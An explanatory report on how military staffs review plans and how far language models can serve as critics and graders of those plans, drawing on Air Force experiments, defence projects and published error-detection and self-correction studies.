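# Language models as critics and graders of military plans

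## How military plans are reviewed, and where language models come in

A military plan sets out how a force will carry out a mission, including which units go where, in what order, with what supplies, and what they do if the enemy surprises them. Officers on a commander's staff write these plans, and other officers check them before anyone acts on them. Armed forces have begun to use large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to draft parts of their plans. These models can also list the faults in a finished plan or give it a score. Researchers don't yet know how far a commander can rely on these reviews, partly because most plans have no correct answer to compare them with. There is little public evidence from military plans, and much of what researchers know about models as checkers comes from other fields.

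### How a staff makes a plan and who checks it

The US Army's standard planning procedure, the military decision-making process, has seven steps. The staff receives a mission, analyses it, develops several courses of action (candidate ways of carrying out the mission), wargames them, compares them, gets the commander's approval for one, and writes the orders. For example, a brigade staff planning to take a town might propose either attacking from the north at night or surrounding the town and waiting. The staff rejects any course of action that would not accomplish the mission, that the unit lacks the time or means to carry out, or that would cause greater losses than the commander could accept. The remaining courses of action must differ enough to give the commander a real choice.

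At the wargame step, the staff checks its own work. Officers talk through each course of action one stage at a time, covering what friendly units do, how the enemy responds, and how friendly units react. The intelligence officer normally plays the enemy. The staff looks for problems that would arise in execution, such as fuel that runs out a day early, two units that need the same bridge, or a decision the commander will have to make without the necessary information.

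A red team is a group whose job is to challenge the plan's reasoning. Its members may sit in on the wargame and argue the other side. *Maximize Your Returns* (Oren, 2026) describes how they can also examine whether the facts and assumptions under the plan are solid. Many officers also use the term for the people who play the enemy, which causes some confusion, because those people may play the enemy well and never check whether their own side's assumptions are true.

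Before an important briefing, many staffs hold a "murder board", an informal rehearsal in which colleagues interrupt and attack the presentation as a sceptical general might. This tends to expose numbers the briefer cannot explain and gaps in the argument.

The plan then goes up to the next headquarters, where reviewers ask whether it fits the larger plan and whether it relies on aircraft, ships or roads that somebody else is also relying on. For the major plans of the US combatant commands (headquarters that each run operations in one region or field), the Joint Staff in Washington coordinates this review. Reviewers ask whether the plan is adequate to the task, feasible, acceptable in cost and risk, complete, and consistent with doctrine. Military lawyers also check whether the target lists, the treatment of civilians and prisoners, and the rules on when troops may use force comply with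 the law of war and fall within the commander's legal authority.

These reviewers ask different questions, so a plan can pass one review and fail another. For example, a lawful plan can fail to provide enough fuel. Anyone who wants a machine to review a plan therefore has to specify which of these reviews it should do.

### The rise and decline of American red teaming

US commanders took up formal red teaming after the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Gerber (2026) recounts in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* that they had overestimated the Iraqi security forces and had not foreseen how purging Baath party members from public life could feed an insurgency. In 2004 the Army founded the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, to teach planners to recognise their own biases and challenge assumptions. Within a decade many combatant commands had adopted similar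 methods.

In 2012 and 2013, Gerber served on the red team of Central Command, which covers the Middle East. Gerber groups the problems such a team looks for into three "failure pathways". The first is bias, where planners assume that the enemy will behave as they would, or overestimate the chance of the outcome they prefer. The second is the blind spot, which comes from divisions within the organisation, as when the people planning an attack never talk to the people who know how allies or the local population will react. The third, which Gerber considers the most dangerous, is the unevaluated assumption, a claim on which the whole plan depends but for which nobody has good evidence.

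A wargame does not reliably catch an unevaluated assumption. According to Gerber, a wargame tests a plan against what the enemy might do and so exposes weaknesses in execution, while red teaming tests the plan's underlying logic. The command's 2013 plans for Afghanistan, for example, assumed that Afghan forces could keep the Taliban from retaking control after the international mission ended, and its plans for Syria assumed that Bashar al-Assad's government would soon collapse. Players who start a wargame from the premise that Afghan forces will hold can test nearly every other part of the plan, but they cannot test that premise.

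Gerber's red team challenged both assumptions. (The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad lasted until the end of 2024.) The planners accepted that the red team might be right but did very little about it. They had no order to write an alternative plan, no incentive to complicate the existing one, and no duty to show decision-makers the alternatives. They would have had just as little reason to act on objections from a machine, however quickly it produced them.

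The Army's red-team school closed in 2021 with no successor. Oren, citing Forbes, says this saved the Army $2.5 million. Gerber blames time pressure, tight resources and dislike of being challenged, and adds that many commands kept the cells that play the enemy but dropped the teams that questioned their own side. According to Oren, a September 2024 search of the Army's personnel system found only 235 red-team positions across the active force, the National Guard and the Reserve. Oren also counted ten mentions of red teaming in the Army's planning manual, which is more than 400 pages long; the equivalent Marine Corps manual has 61 mentions.

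Gerber and Oren both argue for bringing back red teams, citing experience, doctrine and historical cases. Neither offers a controlled comparison of plans that went through a red team with plans that did not. Human red teaming, which a machine critic would supplement or replace, has been poorly measured, so there is no well-established human success rate to compare a machine against.

### When drafting takes a minute

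Automated review has attracted interest because drafting plans has become very fast. The best public evidence comes from a series of US Air Force experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. An Air Force team that works on command networks ran them in Las Vegas in 2025. In each sprint, software companies had about two weeks to build planning tools, which the Air Force then compared with military crews.

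The second sprint, in the summer, dealt with matching aircraft and weapons to targets. People produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). A Department of War release on the same sprint reports that two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A reviewer who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to review one vendor's output.

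The software's plans did need reviewing. The release put its accuracy on a par with people's, but Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the effort, told reporters that its courses of action "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of the software picking a weapon with an infrared seeker without taking cloudy weather into account. Such a fault is much harder to catch than an absurd one, because the plan reads well, the weapon and target are real, and a checker has to know something about seekers and clouds to see what is wrong.

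The third sprint, in September 2025, produced the figures people now quote most. Six companies and one in-house team worked with American, Canadian and British operators on problems such as planning a long-range strike or moving aircraft to new bases. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, that the software generated courses of action in under a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's options were "viable and tactically valid". The human crews took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met that standard.

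The Air Force decided which plans were viable, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Henley does not name the raters or say how many there were, what criteria they applied, whether they knew which plans came from software, or how often they agreed with each other. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, explain "viable and tactically valid" as meaning, in essence, that the plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. Their explanation is useful, but they are commentators, and it can't replace the raters' own instructions. Without those instructions, even the human crews' 48 percent pass rate is hard to interpret. The crews could have planned badly or the raters could have been strict, and these explanations call for different responses.

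Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave Breaking Defense a frank list of further caveats:

- The 97 percent belongs to one tool out of several. Its makers had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written material into a form the software could digest.
- The organisers deliberately took the crews outside their normal training, put them under stress and gave them one hour. Most knew air operations, and the problems also involved the sea, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training.
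- Everyone worked from about 20 pages of unclassified stand-in data, on unfamiliar systems. People forgot or misremembered some of it under pressure, and the software did not.
- Generating courses of action is one step of 13 in the framework that Ohlund's team uses to get to an executable plan. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

So the sprint is good evidence that software can produce many usable options very quickly once somebody has prepared the problem for it, but much weaker evidence that software plans better than a staff working on familiar problems. Earlier experiments sometimes made a more even comparison. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes an Army trial at Fort Leavenworth in which two teams of eight majors and lieutenant colonels did the same planning tasks, one by hand and one with software aids that were not language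 models. The Air Force ran a larger sprint in May 2026, and ExecutiveGov reported that Ohlund said afterwards that the data analysis was still going on.

Fast drafting has moved beyond experiments. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which scans intelligence and operational data and turns it into options for commanders within seconds, as Richards and Arrington describe. If a staff can have a new set of options every minute, the slow step is finding out which of them would fail. In 2021 the Army ended the training that best prepared people to do this.

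### What a checking model does, and where armed forces have tried one

A language model can review a finished plan as a *critic*, which describes the plan's faults in words, or as a *grader*, which gives the plan a score, a pass or fail, or a rank against another plan. If a plan sends a tank company over a bridge too weak to carry it, a good critic would identify the bridge and explain the problem. A grader might return "4 out of 10 for logistics", which makes it easy to sort a hundred plans but doesn't show the staff what to repair. A model may be good at one job and bad at the other, since it could spot the weak bridge and still give the plan a 9. The ratings in the Nellis sprint were grades in this sense. The *drafting model* is the model that wrote all or part of the plan.

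Thunderforge is the best-known military project that includes a critic. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology firms, awarded the project to Scale AI in March 2025, with Microsoft and Anduril as partners. The Indo-Pacific and European commands were to use it first. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*, the system would draft plans and run wargames of alternative courses of action. DefenseScoop (2025) adds that it would compare the advantages, disadvantages and risks of each course of action.

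*Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, a beSpacific post relaying IEEE Spectrum's reporting, gives the fullest public description of the critic. Several "agents" (language models with an assigned role and access to tools) critique a war plan in parallel, each from the perspective of a different military domain, and flag weaknesses that the human planners have missed. The finished system would also run the Pentagon's own simulations. Bryce Goodman, who leads the project at the Defense Innovation Unit, conceded that a model can present a convincing plan that turns out to send a warship through Australia. A model could make the same kind of mistake when checking a plan.

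Indo-Pacific Command tried parts of Thunderforge at a tabletop exercise in June 2025. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that shortly before the exercise, the command's requirements director, Bob Stephenson, said the command was already using a language model for "courses-of-action assessment". Neither the command nor the company has published how many real faults the agents found or missed, or how many false alarms they raised.

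Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page from late 2026, advertises a 36 percent cut in planning time. The aggregator notice *Media Monitor* (2026) reports more narrowly that an unnamed defence research organisation found that teams finished *mission analysis* 36 percent faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. Mission analysis is the second of the Army's seven planning steps and comes before any course of action exists. Even if accurate, the result concerns the speed and quality of early staff work and does not show whether the agents can find faults in a plan. Scale AI's own policy paper, *Agentic Warfare*, calls for side-by-side trials of staffs with and without such tools and says that senior leaders lack "credible proof" of which tools improve the quality of courses of action or the identification of risks.

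The US Army War College has used a model in a role closer to a grader's. *Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield, 2025) describes a three-day classroom game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Each turn, the student teams brief the faculty and hand in a written concept, usually five to ten pages, with a map. The faculty discuss the likely result and load both sides' plans into a language model along with the course material and the scenario book. They ask the model to find where the plans collide and to recommend an outcome.

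In the first run, the faculty gave the model no criteria for that recommendation, so it chose three: risk against decisiveness, how well each plan combined the military domains, and how it dealt with allies. Spahr and colleagues note that these resemble the curriculum. This is somewhat reassuring, but the model had access to the course material and might choose different criteria next time. When the moves led to large-scale combat, the faculty decided the outcome themselves and had the model estimate the losses. They also corrected invented details and sometimes changed results to suit the lesson.

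Spahr and colleagues, who ran the game as a teaching tool, call the results "universally positive", and the participating faculty judged it a success. Their paper gives no figures on how often the model's recommended outcome matched the one that experienced officers would have reached on their own. A headquarters would want those figures before letting a model grade real plans.

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, tried to evaluate models more systematically in a wargame experiment on 28 November 2025, summarised in its *From Strategy to Code* (2025). In one phase, the models played the entire game without people. They told a coherent story but made critical errors of procedure. In another, they helped human players and were better at teaching the rules than at applying them accurately. When the organisers rewrote the rules in a structured format and ran the cooperative game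 again, the models followed the rules much better and gave clearer rulings. The centre published no error counts or scores with these findings. The findings also concern refereeing a game with written rules, which a real plan mostly lacks. Still, the models' errors when playing without people are a warning that a fluent, consistent review of a plan can contain basic mistakes.

### Who checks whom

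A headquarters can have a model review plans in three ways. The simplest is to give the plan back to the model that wrote it and ask for faults or a score. This costs almost nothing and needs no extra software on a classified network. The worry is that a model that did not know about infrared seekers and clouds when it wrote the plan will not know about them when it reviews the plan.

The staff can instead give the plan to a second model, ideally from a different developer. This is closer to using a red team, but only to the extent that the second model has different gaps in its knowledge. Models trained on much the same text may share many of those gaps.

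Several models can also check the same plan. A *panel* is a group of graders whose verdicts the staff combines by average, median or vote. Several critics can also work side by side while the staff pools their lists of faults, and Thunderforge's agents come closest to this arrangement. Agents with different job titles may all run on one underlying model with different instructions, so the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of independent opinions. Scale AI says that each Thunderforge agent draws on "a range of models", but the public descriptions don't list them.

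The choice of model also depends on what a headquarters has available. In early 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Indo-Pacific Command had built AI into its headquarters work more than a year earlier, and it had to speed up a plan to become "model-neutral", according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it's working to adjust* (2026). Stephenson was concerned about losing a tool the staff relied on. A command with only one approved model also has no second model to check the first one's plans.

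## Asking a model to find the faults in a plan

The staff has to decide what any model checking a plan reads, what it looks for and how it reports its findings. An invented plan shows why these choices matter. A brigade is to cross a river at night over two floating bridges, seize the far bank before dawn and hold it while the rest of the division follows. The plan is 30 pages long, with annexes on intelligence, artillery, engineers and supply.

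### What the critic reads

A critic given only the plan can look for contradictions within it, such as two battalions using the same bridge at the same hour. It needs the division's order to judge whether the crossing serves the division's purpose, and intelligence reports to tell whether the enemy's tanks are where the plan puts them. Without a weather forecast, it would also miss an error like that of the Air Force's software, which picked an infrared seeker for a cloudy day. So the critic should normally get the higher headquarters' order and the intelligence along with the plan.

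It is harder to decide whether to give the critic the planners' reasons. Suppose the planners explain that they chose the northern site because the southern bank is too soft for tanks. The critic then won't object that the southern route is shorter, and it can examine the claim about the bank. But a persuasive explanation may also lead it to drop a sound objection. A sensible precaution is for the staff to run the critic without the reasons first, then supply them and ask which findings they answer, keeping both lists.

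Planners also put much of a plan on map overlays, which show boundaries, routes and the lines that units must reach by a set hour. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted a commercial Palantir platform to draft courses of action for battalions. They reported misread data, inconsistent outputs and, most notably, weak handling of graphics. Their tool wrote plans rather than reviewing them, but a critic that reads only the text would also miss what the overlays show, so the staff may have to write the overlay out as coordinates and times.

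Long plans are also harder to check, because a fault may be visible only when page 4 is compared with page 27. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* by inserting errors into research papers. Their OpenAIReview program goes through a paper one passage at a time, checking each against its neighbours and a running summary of definitions, assumptions and claims. With GPT-5.5, it caught 71.6 percent of the errors, compared with 59.8 percent when the same model got the whole paper in one prompt. The gain was especially large for faulty reasoning, where detection rose from 36.8 to 68.4 percent. For the river crossing, the running summary would hold units, times, places, supplies and assumptions.

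### What to ask for

"Find the problems with this plan" is a poor instruction. The best measurement of how poor it is comes from *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), in which a model drafted plans, criticised them and tried again. The task was Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand restacks blocks one at a time into a required arrangement. The full critique instruction contained the puzzle's rules and three steps for every move: look up what must be true before the move, check that it is true, and write down the situation afterwards.

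With the full instruction, 79.5 percent of the final plans were correct. This fell to 74.4 percent without the rules, and to 64.0 percent without both the rules and the three steps. When the researchers told the model only to reason through the plan, 57.5 percent were correct, barely above the figure of about 56 percent with no critique. A staff can ask the same three questions about each step of a crossing. For instance, the bridge must be finished before the tanks move, so the critic should have to find the line in the plan where the bridge is finished.

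That method tests whether the plan can run as written. For its underlying logic, a staff can borrow the techniques of human red teams:

- A *key assumptions check* lists every claim on which the plan depends, including unwritten ones, and asks what evidence supports each and what happens if it is false.
- A *premortem* starts from the premise that the crossing has failed and asks for the most likely account of how. This is useful against optimism, because nobody has to argue first that failure is possible.
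- *Devil's advocacy* builds the best case against a central judgement, such as the choice of the northern site.
- The *enemy's view* asks how the commander on the far bank would defeat the crossing. It helps when planners have assumed that the enemy will behave as they would.

A model told to play devil's advocate will argue against a good plan as readily as against a bad one, so the staff should treat the result as an argument to answer, not as a list of faults. The staff should use the key assumptions check most regularly. Gerber recommends auditing assumptions in every review of a plan, tracking the core ones from one review to the next, and using forecasts to signal when one is starting to fail. This work is tedious for officers, but a model can do it quickly.

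Each technique should probably have its own run, because asking a different question looks like a better use of time than repeating the same one. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran general-purpose models over the papers three times. The models found no additional errors in the repeat runs, although Litvak notes that different sampling settings might have changed that.

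The staff must also choose between one critic for the whole plan and one for each staff function. Thunderforge's agents divide the work by military domain. Separate critics can each use a specialist's checklist, so the supply critic counts fuel and the engineer critic examines the bridges. But they can miss a fault in how the functions fit together, such as artillery changing position when the infantry needs its fire, because each annex may look sound by itself.

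Nguyen and colleagues also tested a program called coarse, which gives sections of a paper to parallel agents, adds one agent with an overview, and then filters the merged comments. With all four of the smaller models they tried, it caught fewer errors than a single prompt did (for example, 20.7 against 31.0 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash). The filtering may explain part of the gap, and dividing a paper by section is different from dividing a plan by staff function. Still, a headquarters that uses specialist critics should add one that reads the whole plan in order.

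### How the critic should report

For every finding, the model should quote the passage it criticizes, state the fault, and say what would happen if nobody fixed it. For example, in a plan for a river crossing, it might quote the line "Smoke hides both bridges from 0200 until dawn", state that the weather annex forecasts wind too strong for smoke to hold, and add that enemy observers could then direct artillery onto the bridges. An officer can check that in a minute. A simple program can also discard any finding whose quotation does not appear in the plan.

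The rule doesn't work for omissions, because a missing paragraph can't be quoted. The critic should instead cite the line in the higher order, or the checklist item, that the plan fails to meet.

The critic should rank its findings by their consequences for the mission, so that a busy staff can leave the least serious ones unread. When Nguyen and colleagues opened their program to the public, users liked 1.44 comments for every one they disliked, and most complaints were about false alarms and nitpicks. The program made more major and moderate comments on weaker papers, but the number of minor comments had little to do with a paper's quality.

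Once a model has listed a plan's faults, someone has to act on them. Gerber proposes that planners record why they set a finding aside. He cites as precedent a US intelligence directive that since 2015 has required analysts to identify their core assumptions, present credible alternatives and document why they rejected them.

### What ordinary software should check

A spreadsheet can check a plan's arithmetic without a language model. In the invented plan, 14 tanks each burn 5 litres per kilometre on an 85-kilometre route, so they need 14 × 85 × 5 = 5,950 litres. If the supply annex provides 4,200 litres, a spreadsheet will show the shortfall every time. It can also reliably check whether the column can clear the bridge before dawn, whether the bridge can carry the heaviest vehicle, and whether a unit appears in two places at once or does not belong to the brigade.

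Computer scientists have a strict version of this check. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) defines a plan as valid only if every action is possible in the situation where it occurs and the final situation meets the goal. A program can check both conditions. Some parts of a military plan fit this definition, such as "cross when the bridge is ready", but others, such as "draw the enemy's attention south", do not.

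One experimental military system already divides the work along these lines. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, describe language models that write timed actions for bombers and fighters, followed by a rule-based program that checks resources, timing and the logic of the actions. The program sends any violation back to the planning model for a local repair. (The system then plays the plan out in a combat simulation, which is another kind of check.)

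Models are no longer bad at such problems, so that is not the reason to use ordinary software. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues at J.P. Morgan (2025) asked GPT-5 to judge whether plans in a simplified test set were valid, and it was right 99.59 percent of the time. The results were worse when GPT-5 translated each plan into a formal description for a checking program. The program gave no usable verdict on 6.87 percent of the plans and was right on 95.89 percent of the rest. Some translations also passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan.

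A checking program's results are only as reliable as the data it receives. Planners do better to enter distances, loads and times in tables from the start than to have a model extract them from prose afterwards. An officer can trace the program's calculations line by line, and the critic model can use the program's output and concentrate on finding other faults.

### Fifteen findings on a river crossing

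Before relying on a critic, a staff can test it on a plan with planted faults. In an invented example, two officers add six faults to the river-crossing plan after the brigade's reviewers have approved it.

| Planted fault | Did the critic find it? |
|---|---|
| Fuel for 60 km on an 85 km route | Yes |
| A 70-tonne tank on a bridge that carries 60 tonnes | Yes |
| Artillery changing position when it should cover the crossing | Yes |
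| A smoke screen despite a forecast of strong wind | Yes |
| No paragraph on what to do if the enemy destroys a bridge (the officers deleted it) | No |
| An assumption that the river will stay at its present level, though the enemy holds a dam upstream | No |

The critic makes 15 findings, and four match planted faults. Other officers judge the remaining 11 and decide that three are real faults that nobody planted. One of these is that ambulances have no way back, because both bridges carry traffic only forward. Of the other eight, three are misreadings of the plan and five are true but trivial.

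*Recall* is the share of the planted faults that the critic found, here 4/6, or 67 percent. *Precision* is the share of its findings that are real faults, here 7/15, or 47 percent. The three unplanted faults it found count towards precision but not recall, because nobody knows how many other unplanted faults the plan contains.

The recall figure makes this critic look better than it is. A spreadsheet or a timetable program would have caught three of the four faults it found, and the two it missed could make the brigade lose its foothold on the far bank. The sample is also very small. With four of six faults found, the 95 percent confidence interval for recall is about 30 to 90 percent, so the result is consistent with either a poor critic or an excellent one. A better test would use dozens of faults across several plans and report recall separately for arithmetic, omissions and assumptions.

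Vague findings can inflate recall as well. "The timeline is tight" applies to nearly any river crossing, and a lenient marker might match it to the artillery fault. The marker should count a finding only if it identifies the right passage and gives the right reason. Running the critic on the approved plan without the planted faults is a good control, because a finding that also appears there was not a response to the planted fault.

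Precision depends on which comments the officers count as real. If they include the five trivial ones, it rises from 47 to 80 percent without any change in the critic. If they count only the planted faults, it falls to 27 percent, and the critic gets no credit for noticing the stranded ambulances. Precision also gives the overloaded bridge the same weight as a spelling mistake. And officers who share the planners' assumptions may mark a correct challenge as a false alarm. If the critic had raised the dam, for example, somebody might well have called it far-fetched.

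Precision and recall are only meaningful together. A critic that reported only the overloaded bridge would have 100 percent precision but 17 percent recall.

### What planted-fault tests have found

Most published tests of this kind use research papers and computer code, not military plans. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, the best system caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, because different models tended to find different errors, though models can also miss the same ones. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system mentioned that it was missing.

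A critic may miss unevaluated assumptions because planners often leave them unwritten. Litvak cites earlier research in which models were bad at identifying deleted passages even when they had both versions of the document. A checklist of what every crossing plan must contain would help a critic or a program look for some omissions, but not for assumptions that nobody thought to list.

Recall figures from different tests are hard to compare, because recall depends heavily on how well the testers hid the faults. Litvak's first batch was so easy that the models caught nearly everything, and he had to start again with subtler faults. *FLAWS* (2025) used 713 inserted errors, each undermining a key claim in a scientific paper. GPT-5 identified 39.1 percent of them, even when allowed ten candidate passages per paper. Litvak's best result came from the newer GPT-5.5, which may account for some of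 the difference between the two results. A headquarters choosing between critics should test them all on the same faulty plans.

Precision, the share of a model's comments that are correct, has had less attention, and Litvak did not measure it. His best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and nobody checked how many of those that matched no planted error were right. The same model without extended reasoning made 704 comments and caught five fewer errors. A staff officer who receives fifty comments on a 30-page plan would want to know what share of them are worth spending an hour on.

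OpenAI had faced the same problem two years earlier with computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid programmers to hide bugs in code written by ChatGPT. To keep the bugs subtle, they asked the programmers to check that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three tries. The researchers then trained a model, CriticGPT, to write comments tied to quoted lines of code. It caught substantially more bugs than contractors who spent around fifty minutes on each review.

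The model also reported nonexistent bugs far more often than people did. Critics that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. The researchers could adjust this trade-off by making critiques longer or shorter, but they did not know which balance was best. For a military staff, the best balance depends on how much harm a missed fault could do and how much time is available. Spending ten minutes on a false alarm is worthwhile if missing a real fault could sink a tank in a river, but not if the commander needs an answer in ten minutes.

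McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot than bugs ChatGPT had produced by itself. Officers who plant faults face the same problem, because they may unconsciously choose mistakes that officers make rather than those the drafting model makes. Some of the planted faults should therefore come from a file of real errors in earlier drafts.

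### Can a model check its own plan?

Early evidence was discouraging. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write Blocksworld plans, check them and revise them for up to 15 rounds. It solved 55 of 100 problems, compared with 40 when it answered once and 88 when a conventional checking program supplied the feedback. Its self-critique fell short because it approved almost every plan, including 38 of the 45 final plans that were wrong.

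A few months later, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), by the same group, reported the opposite error. It added an arithmetic puzzle, a disguised version of Blocksworld and a task in which the model colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match. When GPT-4 checked its own answers in the colouring task, it rejected 113 of 118 correct ones, often citing links that did not exist, and its success rate fell from 16 to 2 percent. Using an outside checking program instead improved results in every task, and so did asking GPT-4 the same question up to 25 times, without any critique, until the program accepted an answer. Most of the benefit came from many attempts and a reliable checker.

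Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found a similar decline on ordinary questions. After two rounds of self-correction, GPT-4's score on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 to 89.0 percent. Earlier studies had reported gains, but in several of them the researchers had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which a staff with a draft plan cannot do.

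Researchers have since learned to give models better instructions. Bohnet and colleagues used models from October 2024, before reasoning models were common, and had them critique plans step by step. This still raised success on the smaller Blocksworld problems from 49.8 to 89.3 percent when the model voted five times on each verdict. A perfect outside checker would have raised it to 91.5 percent. Success rose from 60.7 to 93.2 percent on a puzzle about moving packages between cities by truck and plane, but only from 18.9 to 32.8 percent on a harder version with more packages.

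Models have also become much better at judging whether a plan follows its rules. In the test by Ramani and colleagues, GPT-4o was right about 80.37 percent of the plans, and GPT-5 was almost perfect. The 2023 finding that a model can't verify a simple plan is out of date. But the models in this test had complete rules to work from, and they only had to say whether each plan was valid, not what was wrong with it.

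Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, do some of the checking unprompted. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that they correct themselves in roughly 21 to 55 percent of responses, against 3 to 15 percent for comparison models, but that their confidence matches their accuracy no better than the comparison models' does. A separate review may add less when the model has already checked its answer, but a model's confidence in its own plan is still a poor reason to skip the review.

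How much a model improves its answers by revising them now depends mainly on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to revise their own answers without outside help. On logic problems where a model can test an answer against explicit conditions, revision removed about 66 percent of the errors and made a correct answer wrong in at most 2.1 percent of cases. On general reasoning and expert knowledge questions, that figure rose to as much as 13.25 percent. The strongest model in the study, Gemini Pro, corrected 10.56 percent of its answers to a set of expert questions but made 9.32 percent wrong, so its overall score barely changed.

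Self-correction can work even worse when models must predict from little evidence. *RiskCueBench* (2026) tested whether models could foresee danger from early clues in video, and self-correction cut their accuracy by 15 to 26 percentage points. In some cases, a model replaced a correct first judgement with speculation. The researchers think the models lacked evidence rather than reasoning ability. Video clips are very different from war plans, but predicting whether an enemy reserve will move tonight also means judging from limited evidence.

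A military plan contains both sorts of question. Given complete data and a good instruction, self-critique should now work well for checking whether the brigade can cross in the order and time stated. But the drafting model has no more evidence about whether the enemy will open the dam on its second reading than on its first, and studies of self-correction give little reason to expect a better answer.

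### Revising until the critic is satisfied

In a draft, critique and revise loop, a drafting model writes a plan, a critic lists its faults, and the drafting model rewrites the plan using that list. The loop repeats until the critic approves the plan or the number of rounds reaches the staff's limit. In Bohnet and colleagues' experiments, much of the gain came in the first round, with smaller gains up to the tenth.

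The loop works well when the critic is reliable, such as a program that checks fuel. It can also help when the first instruction left something out, but adding the missing requirement to that instruction is simpler. On a writing task with required content, Huang, Chen and colleagues found that some of the reported benefit of self-correction arose because only the feedback prompt had spelled out the requirement. When they put it in the original instruction, the first answers scored 81.8 percent, and revision lowered that to 75.1. If the critic repeatedly flags plans for lacking an alternative crossing site, the staff should tell the drafting model to include one.

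With an unreliable critic, the loop selects for plans that the critic approves, whether or not they are sound. Suppose 40 percent of drafts are sound, and the critic approves 95 percent of sound drafts and 20 percent of unsound ones. Of every 100 first drafts, it approves 38 sound ones and 12 unsound ones, and the loop sends the other 50 back for rewriting. If each rewrite is equivalent to a fresh draft, and the loop runs until every plan is approved, 76 percent of the final plans will be sound. In general, if *p* is the share of drafts that are sound, and *a* and *b* are the critic's approval rates for sound and unsound drafts, the final share of sound plans is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

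That is an improvement on 40 percent. But the critic has approved all the final plans, including the quarter that are unsound, so its approval no longer separates sound plans from unsound ones. In 2023, GPT-4 passed at least 80 percent of unsound drafts. If the critic passes 80 percent, only 44 percent of the final plans are sound, and the loop has achieved almost nothing. Bohnet and colleagues saw this pattern in practice. Their critic very rarely rejected a correct plan, and the errors that built up over the rounds were wrong plans it had approved.

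This arithmetic applies to fresh drafts. The results can be worse when the drafting model reads the critic's objections and revises the plan to answer them. Suppose the critic does object that the crossing depends on the river staying low. The drafting model can add "Engineers will monitor the water level throughout," and the critic may well approve, but monitoring won't save the bridges if the enemy opens the dam. Each round removes only the faults that the critic can detect, and the plan reads better each time even though the other faults remain.

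Revision can also damage parts that were right. In a word-association game that Stav and colleagues used, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99 percent of turns and scored lower as a result. They suggest treating a revision rate that high as a warning that the instruction needs changing. The repair step in *IFPV* limits the risk by sending the planning model the specific violation. A staff can also limit it by forbidding changes to any paragraph that no finding mentions.

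A headquarters that uses the loop should have an officer choose which findings go back to the drafting model, and should stop after two or three rounds. A critic not used in the loop, or an officer who has seen neither the objections nor the earlier drafts, should then read the final version. Staff can also test the loop by planting a fault in the first draft. If they plant the dam assumption and the final version has only gained a sentence about monitoring the water, the loop has improved the wording without fixing the fault.

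## Scoring a plan: the rubric and the grader's freedom

If software has drafted forty ways for the invented brigade to cross its river, a score can show the staff which five an officer should spend the evening reviewing. The score depends on the plan, but also on the form of the grade, the wording of the rubric and how much discretion the grader has.

### What form should the grade take?

The examples in this table are invented.

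| Form of grade | Example for the river crossing | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist item | "Does the plan name another crossing site in case the enemy destroys a bridge?" Pass or fail | Finding omissions; letting an officer check the grade | Misses any fault that nobody listed |
| Points per category | Supply 1 of 3, timing 2 of 2 | Showing where a plan is weak | Graders supply their own meaning if the levels are vague |
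| One overall score | 64 of 100 | Rough sorting of many plans | Nobody can tell what moved the number |
| Choice between two plans | The northern crossing beats the southern one | Deciding between close alternatives | The better plan may still be a bad one |

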